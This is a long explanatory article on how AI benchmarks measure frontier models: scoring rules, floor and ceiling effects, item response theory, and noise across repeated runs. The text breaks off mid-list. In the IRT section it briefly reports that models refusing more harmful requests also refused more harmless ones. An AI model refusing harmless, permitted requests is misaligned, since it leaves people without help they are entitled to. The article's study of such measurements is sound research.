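# What makes a benchmark good for measuring frontier AI

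## What a benchmark score is used for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs, and a model that handles more of them correctly gets a higher score. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way and adds that designers often intend the tasks to represent real-world use. Most of the benchmarks in the news test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, are hard to measure because a test that was difficult for last year's models may be easy for this year's.

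Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new model. These scores influence which models people adopt, what researchers work on and what the public hears about AI progress, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks. How much weight a score deserves depends on how it was produced and what the reader wants to learn from it.

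### How a score comes about

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a proposed language for specifying benchmarks precisely, defines a benchmark as B = (P, S, D). The program P fixes the format of inputs and outputs. For example, the input might be a question with answer options, and the output a single letter. The dataset D holds the tasks, and the scoring function S converts each output into points. The definition deliberately excludes the AI system. A score belongs to a run, R = (B, AI), which pairs one benchmark with one system.

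Whoever runs a benchmark also has to decide how to put the questions to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, calls this test setup the "evaluation protocol" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The protocol covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the answers.

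GPQA Diamond, for example, is a widely used science test drawn from a larger set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of the larger set right. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out.

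A model earns 1 point for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and its score is the average, usually written as a percentage. GPT-4's 39% therefore means it answered about 77 of the 198 questions correctly. Each question is worth about half a percentage point.

Someone who picked answers at random would get about 25% on a test with four options per question. This chance baseline makes the 39% score less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. For a score of 0.39, *k* is about 0.19. This is only a rough correction, because real models may have partial knowledge that lets them rule out some of the options. Tasks that require a free answer, such as a number or a working program, have a chance baseline close to zero but are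 harder to grade. Open-ended answers often need a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains, and often a second language model to apply it.

A model can even score below chance if it fails to put its answers in the required form. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, found that three small models scored only 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond because the strict scoring rule gave them no credit for such answers. The setup matters for strong models as well. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, a difference of about 20 questions. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not trace it further, since testers often leave out which prompt they used and how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers.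 It is therefore risky to compare scores from different laboratories' setups.

Even when the setup is fixed, a score can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on these exact questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on all questions like them. Most people who quote a score care about the second. It is also less certain, because the 198 questions are then only a sample, and a solid lead on them may not carry over to others.

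### Ranking, tracking and deciding

The most familiar use of a benchmark score is to rank today's best models. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski argues that benchmarks will survive their many flaws for as long as people want a quick way to see which new model is better. Ranking depends only on the differences among a handful of models, all perhaps released within a few months of each other, so it doesn't matter whether 60% is a good score in absolute terms. A benchmark stops being useful for ranking when it is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer reliably separate the best models.

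Following progress over years is harder, because one test has to give informative scores both to a weak model from some years ago and to a strong one from today. Benchmarks tend instead to saturate and be replaced by harder ones, as the newsletter Understanding AI describes. After MMLU, a broad exam-style test, saturated, its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a harder one, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% on the new test when it was released in early 2025, and the leading model in spring 2026 scored 44.7%. These scores don't show how much harder the new test is than MMLU, so results from the two tests don't form a single record of progress. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number per model estimated from scores on many benchmarks, is an attempt to track progress as one benchmark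 replaces another.

Even within one benchmark, equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is not necessarily 50% better at maths. Similarly, rises from 20% to 40% and from 70% to 90% may represent very different amounts of progress.

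The third use is to judge whether a model has reached a level that matters for a decision. The score is compared with a fixed threshold rather than with other models' scores. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to particular precautions once a model reaches a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

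Some safety thresholds depend on how fast AI capabilities improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's own research work plausibly explains the difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold for three leading companies, progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, and discusses the ECI as a way to measure it. Detecting such changes in speed requires a measure that stays consistent over years, so the scores used to track progress also inform decisions about safety. Scores may still not determine whether a company declares a threshold met. In an amended securities filing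 of November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared its threshold met based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

A threshold also has to mean something outside the test. Experts scored 65% on GPQA's questions, but a model that scores higher cannot necessarily do science at PhD level, because research involves a lot besides answering such questions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, concludes more narrowly on its podcast that models that do well on GPQA Diamond are good at answering questions of that kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal an evaluator may have.

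A hypothetical example shows how these uses differ. A maker of laboratory instruments writes 200 free-answer questions about diagnosing faults in its machines. Its own technicians average 70%, and the company will let a model advise customers unaided once it clearly outscores them. Later the company writes a second, harder test, and six models take both.

| Model | Release | First test | Harder test |
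|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 9% | 0% |
| B | 2024 | 34% | 0% |
| C | 2025 | 73% | 2% |
| D | early 2026 | 97% | 22% |
| E | mid-2026 | 98% | 41% |
| F | late 2026 | 98% | 58% |

The first test shows progress from 2023 to 2025 well. It also works for the decision, because D, E and F score far above the technicians' average, while C is only six questions above it, which could be luck. It doesn't help in choosing among D, E and F, since E and F tie and D is two questions behind. The harder test separates those three easily, but anyone who had only that test would conclude that there was no progress between 2023 and 2024.

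### Floor and ceiling

The two zeros in the table show a floor effect, and the two scores of 98% show a ceiling effect. Epoch AI explains that really bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while really good and extremely good models both score 100%, so a benchmark is only useful for comparing models in the middle.

A benchmark may not show differences in ability between models that score near the bottom or top of its range. Suppose two models each solve 2% of a set of hard programming tasks. One may make no progress on the rest, while the other gets most of the way through half of them and fails at the last step. If the scoring rule credits only finished work, both get 2%. Two models that score 98% may also differ by a little or a lot, but the test has too few unsolved tasks left to measure the difference. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that is sensitive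 only within a certain range of capability.

The floor and the ceiling are not always 0% and 100%. On four-option questions the floor is around 25%, and a few wrong entries in the answer key lower the ceiling. Evaluators also avoid relying on scores close to either limit. For the versions of its index that cover a single field, such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95%, after normalization, on at least two benchmarks in that field, because results would otherwise be too noisy.

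How much these effects matter depends on how the score is used. They make it useless for ranking models. For a decision, a score at the ceiling may be enough, as with the instrument maker. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of what AI can do with a number. A score at the floor is riskier to rely on, because 0% shows that a model can't yet do the tasks but not how close it is to doing them. People who use such a test for early warning may therefore get very little warning.

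### What to look for in a benchmark

One way to check a benchmark is to see whether models that do well on it also do well on others. The usual measure is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and around 0 if they show no straight-line trend.

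A rank correlation is calculated the same way, but it uses each model's rank (first, second, third) instead of its score. It equals 1 whenever two benchmarks put the models in the same order, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, which is high for tests of such different things.

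A good benchmark's scores agree with other evidence of capability. More basically, the models of interest should score well above the floor and well below the ceiling. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. The tested models should also span a range of release dates, especially if the benchmark is used to track progress, because scores from only this year's models can't be compared with those from earlier years. Scores should also have little noise, meaning scatter around what a model's capability would predict. If repeating the same test can move a score by three points, a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Adding questions helps reduce this noise.

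It also matters whether outsiders can inspect the tasks, the answers and the models' outputs. Epoch AI publishes detailed logs of many of its own runs so that readers can see how each answer was scored. The Network recommends that evaluators read through test items where they can, but it also points out that private questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

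The last criterion is relevance, whether the benchmark measures something people have reason to care about. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report results as if they were the capability itself, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems counts as good at mathematical reasoning. Developers have an incentive to exploit this habit. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for pushing up scores while the model lags in the underlying abilities. Even a benchmark with a wide score range, little noise and fully public tasks can mislead people about a model trained this way.

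## Measurement theory: difficulty, slope and the precision of a score

Benchmarks separate models poorly near their floor and ceiling, and item response theory lets researchers calculate how poorly. This branch of statistics estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. AI researchers have the same problem, because few models are tested on all the same benchmarks.

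The older way to mark a test is to count the right answers. The same student then gets a high mark on an easy test and a low mark on a hard one, and *The Basics of Item Response Theory* points out that the student's underlying ability can't be found from the marks alone. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, started from the related problem that the peculiarities of a test's questions can sharply change how the scores are distributed. Lord and others shifted attention from the whole test to the single question, or item. Each item has a curve that shows the probability of a right answer at every level of ability.

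Lord based his early curves on the normal distribution, and they were laborious to compute. The statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out a logistic version, which has almost the same shape and is easier to handle, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler one in 1960. Few testing programmes used these models before the 1980s, but nearly all large ones do now.

### The logistic curve

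Epoch AI uses the logistic curve for whole benchmarks:

μ = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here μ (mu) is the score a model should get on average, as a fraction between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in points on the same scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope α (alpha) sets how fast the expected score rises with capability, and exp is the exponential function.

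Capability and difficulty affect the expected score only through their difference, C − D. If they are equal, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. So the difficulty of a benchmark is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises well above that level and 0% as it falls well below, which gives the curve its S shape.

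The slope is easiest to understand through odds, the ratio of μ to 1 − μ. Rearranging the formula gives ln(μ/(1 − μ)) = α(C − D), so each extra index point multiplies the odds by exp(α). With a slope of 0.21, this factor is about 1.23, whether the model starts at 10% or 90%.

The index scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

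Psychologists apply the same formula to one question at a time, with μ as the probability of a right answer. They call it the two-parameter model, after the difficulty and the slope. Rasch's version gives every question the same slope. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested that restriction on eight benchmarks of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, using answers from up to 192 models. They rejected it on all eight, because slopes varied roughly tenfold across the questions in each benchmark.

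*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach behind the Epoch index. It uses whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no public results for single questions. The slope then reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, so the curve is steep when the tasks are similarly difficult and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

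### A steep benchmark and a shallow one

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and its slope is 0.08. ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, and its slope is 0.21. These are the expected scores:

| Capability (index points) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
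| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

We can find the width of each curve by solving the formula for capability, which gives C = D + ln(μ/(1 − μ))/α. At a score of 80% the odds are 4, so the model's capability is ln 4/α points above the benchmark's difficulty. At 20% the odds are 1/4, and because ln(1/4) = −ln 4, its capability is the same distance below. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 2·ln 4/α index points, or about 2.77/α, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

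Epoch AI found that the index values of the best models rose by 14 points per year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). At that rate, the best models would cross these widths, from 20% to 80%, in about two and a half years on a benchmark like WeirdML and 11 months on one like ARC-AGI. Faster progress would shorten both periods in proportion. So a shallow benchmark is better for following progress over several years, while a steep one is better for separating models of similar capability, if its difficulty is close to their level.

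### From a score to a capability

The noise in scores, measured by its standard deviation σ (sigma), includes luck, differences in test setup and the particular strengths of each model. How much it blurs an estimate of capability depends on how fast the curve rises at that point. Differentiating the formula gives the rate:

dμ/dC = αμ(1 − μ)

The rate is highest at a score of 50%, where it equals α/4. That is about 5 percentage points of score per index point on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If a score is typically off by σ, the capability estimate is typically off by σ divided by this rate:

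uncertainty in C ≈ σ/(αμ(1 − μ))

If both benchmarks had noise of 4 percentage points, a score of 50% would determine capability to within about 0.8 index points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Precision depends on the ratio of slope to noise, so a steep slope isn't enough by itself. WeirdML would match ARC-AGI's precision at the midpoint if WeirdML's noise were only 1.5 percentage points.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, who created WeirdML, and Mathias Bynke base their essay *A benchmark is a sensor* on this calculation. They plot the uncertainty in capability against capability. The uncertainty is lowest where capability matches the benchmark's difficulty, and it grows as scores approach the floor or the ceiling. Psychologists usually plot information, which is 1 divided by the squared uncertainty, so their curve peaks where this one is lowest.

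The worked example uses Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark. A hypothetical score of 50% gives an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% gives 176 ± 4, so the uncertainty is about 5.3 times as large at 95%. The formula gives the same factor, because μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, and 0.25/0.0475 ≈ 5.3. Slope and noise cancel out of this ratio, so it applies to every benchmark with a logistic curve and constant noise.

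Even ±4 slightly understates the uncertainty, because dividing by the rate treats the curve as a straight line, when it actually flattens further above 95%. The two estimates in the example imply a slope of about 0.20 and a noise of just under 4 percentage points. Scores that far below and above 95% correspond to index values of about 173 and 183. A score near the ceiling therefore gives a fairly good lower bound on capability but a poor upper bound.

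### Does noise shrink near the ends?

Ihle and Bynke assume that the noise is the same at every score, but warn that this works badly near 0% and 100%, where actual scores scatter less. Epoch AI instead assumes that the noise is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise when μ is 50%. This noise shrinks towards zero as μ approaches 0% or 100%.

Sampling error has the same form. If a model answers *n* independent questions and has probability μ of getting each one right, its average score has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/*n*), which is small when the model gets almost everything right.

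Dividing Epoch AI's noise by the rate αμ(1 − μ) gives an uncertainty of 2σ_b/(α√(μ(1 − μ))). Going from 50% to 95% now multiplies the uncertainty by √(0.25/0.0475), or about 2.3. Each factor under shrinking noise is the square root of the factor under constant noise:

| Score | Uncertainty relative to 50%, constant noise | Uncertainty relative to 50%, shrinking noise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
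| 90% or 10% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% or 5% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% or 1% | 25 | 5.0 |

The choice between constant and shrinking noise affects what one can conclude from high scores. In the FrontierMath example, assuming shrinking noise would change the estimate from 176 ± 4 to about 176 ± 1.7. If two models score 95% and 97% on that benchmark, the curve puts them 2.6 index points apart. Under constant noise, the uncertainty of that gap is between 7 and 8 points, so the lead means almost nothing. Under shrinking noise, it is just under 3 points, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is more capable.

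Whether noise shrinks as scores approach 100% also affects how much a nearly saturated benchmark should count in a capability index. A score of 95% carries about a fifth as much information as a score of 50% if noise shrinks, and about 1/28 as much if it doesn't. Shrinking noise is the more plausible assumption. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a constant scatter of 4 percentage points around an expected score of 99% is impossible in practice, and Ihle and Bynke's own observations also support shrinking noise.

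The assumption about noise also affects which benchmark is better for a given model. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI had equal noise at the midpoint, ARC-AGI would give the more precise estimate for models within about 11 index points of the benchmarks' shared difficulty under constant noise, and within about 18 under shrinking noise. Outside that range, WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, would be more precise.

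### Spending a thousand questions

Ihle and Bynke describe a trade-off in designing a benchmark with a limited number of questions, say 1,000. Making the questions equally difficult gives high precision in a narrow band of capability, while varying their difficulty gives lower precision over a wide range.

The size of the trade-off follows from the information in a single question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's slope and *P* is the probability of a right answer. The information is largest when *P* is 50% and close to zero when a model nearly always or nearly never gets the question right. If the questions are independent, their information adds up, and the uncertainty in the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

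Suppose that every question has a slope of 0.2. One version of the test puts all 1,000 questions at a difficulty of 150, and another spreads them evenly between 100 and 200. Counting only sampling luck, the uncertainty in capability is as follows:

| Capability | All questions at 150 | Questions spread from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±0.3 | ±0.7 |
| 160 | ±0.5 | ±0.7 |
| 170 | ±1.2 | ±0.7 |
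| 190 | ±8.6 | ±0.8 |

The narrow test is more than twice as precise as the broad test at 150, and it remains more precise up to about 14 points on either side. Beyond that it soon becomes useless. The broad test keeps nearly the same precision across most of its range, because harder questions become informative as easier ones become uninformative. However, most of its questions are much too easy or much too hard for any given model.

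The expected score also rises faster on the narrow test. A model needs to gain about 14 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the narrow test and about 60 on the broad one. The broad test as a whole therefore has a slope of only about 0.05, although every question in it has a slope of 0.2. This means a benchmark can have a shallow slope even when its questions are good.

Which version is better depends on the purpose. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* describes the ideal general-purpose test as one with the same high precision at every level of ability, though it adds that this is hard to achieve. For a decision that depends on one threshold, the narrow test is better if its questions' difficulty is close to that threshold. Adding questions improves precision at every level, but halving the uncertainty from sampling luck takes four times as many.

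Some questions provide no information about the models that answered them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions. They had to drop 1,685 questions (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer. Most were questions that all the models got right. Such questions may still be useful for weaker or stronger models.

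Adaptive testing avoids part of the trade-off. A computer chooses the most informative question given the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. The questions can span a wide range of difficulty while each model answers only those near its level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way were enough to recover the full scores on several of their safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

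This works only if the estimates of difficulty and slope are good, and they may not be when they come from few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated slope in the second half. Adding statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 68%. A very steep slope estimated from a small group of models is therefore likely to be partly luck, and any precision calculated from it will be overstated.

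### Where the logistic curve may fail

The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but blind guessing on four-option questions already gives 25%. Psychologists deal with this by adding a third parameter, a floor *c*:

μ = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

With *c* at 0.25, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 62.5%, not 50%. A score of 30% on such a test is only a fifteenth of the way from chance to a perfect score, so it lies on the flat part of the curve even though it may look safely above the floor.

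Chance baselines can also differ within one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses results from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with 2 to 19 answer options per question. Guessing gives 50% on some tasks and about 5% on others, so the average score has no simple chance baseline.

It is less clear that adding a floor to the formula improves the results for AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. But their models wrote free-form replies, so this is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that a floor consistently helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but gave mixed results on other benchmarks. It also warns that a language model's floor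 may come from memorised answers or a preference for certain options rather than from guessing. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared versions of the formula with one to four parameters and found no consistent gain from the extra parameters.

The fourth parameter is a ceiling below 100%, which a benchmark has if some of its answer keys are wrong. Land and Bikel estimate a ceiling for each question and treat a low one as a clue that the key is wrong, because even the strongest models appear to fail a question with a wrong key. If 4% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and models never match them, the highest attainable score is 96%, and a model that scores 95% has answered about 99% of the sound questions correctly. The estimate of its capability is about 24 times as uncertain as at the midpoint under constant noise, and about 5 times under shrinking noise. The ordinary logistic curve would put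 these figures at 5.3 and 2.3.

Difficulty is hard to estimate for new benchmarks on which few models do well. Most of the scores lie on the lower flat part of the curve, where they give little information about the midpoint. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason.

The S shape is an assumption even when there is no floor or ceiling to account for. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in their 1,324 benchmark scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fit.

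The precision of a score depends on which of the two shapes the curve has. A straight line rises at the same rate everywhere, so with constant noise a score of 95% would be as precise as a score of 50%. Some benchmarks may behave like this. On the broad test above, the expected score rises by nearly one percentage point per index point from a capability of about 115 to about 185. The factors of 5.3 and 2.3 are therefore best treated as rules of thumb, most reliable for benchmarks whose tasks are similar in difficulty.

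A single number also can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for such patterns by giving each model and each question a position on a shared map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely it is to answer correctly, given its overall performance and the question's difficulty.

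How serious this is depends on what the benchmarks measure. On the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation among models. One reason is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a better score on one benchmark often came with a worse score on another. Capability benchmarks fit a single number better. For those with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. The remaining specialisation appears as noise in the precision formula, and adding more questions of the same kind won't remove it.

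The scale is also disputed. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis applies the objection about unequal steps in raw scores to every measure of AI capability. The even spacing of the index comes from the logistic formula, in which each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting all the curves to match would leave every predicted score and the order of the models unchanged, but the ±4 at an index value of 176 would become a larger number.

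## Repeated runs: how much of a score difference is noise

The precision formulas treat σ, the noise in a score, as given. That noise comes from the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, and the test setup, such as the prompt or the tools the model can use. Evaluators can reduce the effect of chance by asking more questions or by asking each one several times. Neither method removes the effect of a difference in setup, which can shift a score far more than chance does.

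### The choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the ordinary statistics of experiments to language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample for estimating what NIST calls generalized accuracy, the score on all questions of that kind. The standard error is the typical size of the error in this estimate. If a model gets a share p of n right-or-wrong questions correct, the sampling-error formula gives

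SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In percentage points, this comes to:

| Questions | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a model that gets 50% on 50 questions, that range is 36% to 64%. With 1,000 questions, it is 47% to 53%.

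Benchmark questions are rarely chosen at random. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which questions were drawn, but not for any bias from deliberate selection, such as the expert screening used to build GPQA Diamond.

The formula also assumes the questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. About 1,000 independent questions would have given the same precision. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, the same precision as about 700 independent questions would give. The correction made little difference on RACE-H, another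 reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage.

### Randomness in the answers

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Let x be its probability of answering a particular question correctly. Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts:

SE² = (variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x))/n

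Suppose a model has probability x of answering a given question correctly. The variance of x across questions reflects the choice of questions, and the average of x(1 − x) reflects randomness in the answers. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are 1/12 and 1/6, so randomness in the answers accounts for two-thirds of the total variance.

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by K. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Under the same assumptions, the standard error on a 198-question test would fall from 3.6 points with one answer per question to 2.2 points with 16. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and its standard errors for eight leading models range from 2.0 to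 3.2 points.

Repetition helps much more if one cares only about accuracy on these exact questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions then adds no error. In the same example, the uncertainty falls from 2.9 points after one run to 0.7 after 16.

Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, again with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every x becomes 0 or 1. The variance of x triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of the error.

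### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer separate samples of questions, the squared standard error of the difference between their scores is the sum of their squared standard errors. If they answer the same questions, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of this luck cancels out:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. It is usually positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

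Suppose that model A gets 150 of 200 questions right and model B gets 140, a lead of 5 percentage points. If we ignore that they answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Now suppose that both models got 135 questions right, A alone got 15 right and B alone got 5 right. Both got the other 45 wrong, so their results differ on only 20 questions. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the lead is more than twice that, which makes it significant at the usual 95% level. This calculation requires results for each question, which a table of total scores doesn't provide.

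Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. It trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is too large to be explained by noise, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests.

The same statistics show how many questions a benchmark needs. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The figure of 969 doesn't match the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models. Miller's formula gives about 727 questions for that correlation and 969 for a correlation of one-third. Both figures leave out randomness in the answers. When it is included, with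 one answer per question from each model and x spread evenly as before, the formula gives about 3,600 questions.

Small benchmarks can therefore detect only large differences. For a test with 198 questions, Miller puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Correcting the slip lowers these to about 12.9 and 6.8. So a two-point lead on GPQA Diamond is very weak evidence that one model is better.

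### Signal and noise

A benchmark can tolerate more noise when the models' scores are further apart. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studies this for developers choosing training data. Developers can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small models and hope that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Small models' scores predict the best dataset for a large model much better on some benchmarks than on others.

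The study used 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and 465 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some were models of several sizes trained on 25 different datasets. Others formed a series of increasing size, used to predict the scores of larger models. The study also tested 73 other open models and the last 30 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 2 models in four sizes.

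They defined the two quantities as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing power

noise = standard deviation/average score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

The noise here is mostly variation in scores as training continues. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, a one-billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. The researchers also trained 20 models of this size, varying the random starting values in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks that were noisy across checkpoints also tended to be noisy across both groups of models (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so checkpoints can be used to estimate noise from training without training many models.

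To test the usefulness of the signal-to-noise ratio, Heineman and colleagues checked whether scores from small models ranked each pair of the 25 datasets in the same order as scores from models with one billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone, but the ratio explained 63% of its variation across benchmarks (R = 0.79). In a separate test, they predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters from those of smaller models. Noise in the large model's scores explained 43% of the variation in the size of the prediction errors.

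Three changes to the benchmarks or the scoring helped:

- **Dropping noisy parts.** The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a better ratio together than the full test, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, six topics were enough for a gain of 5 points.
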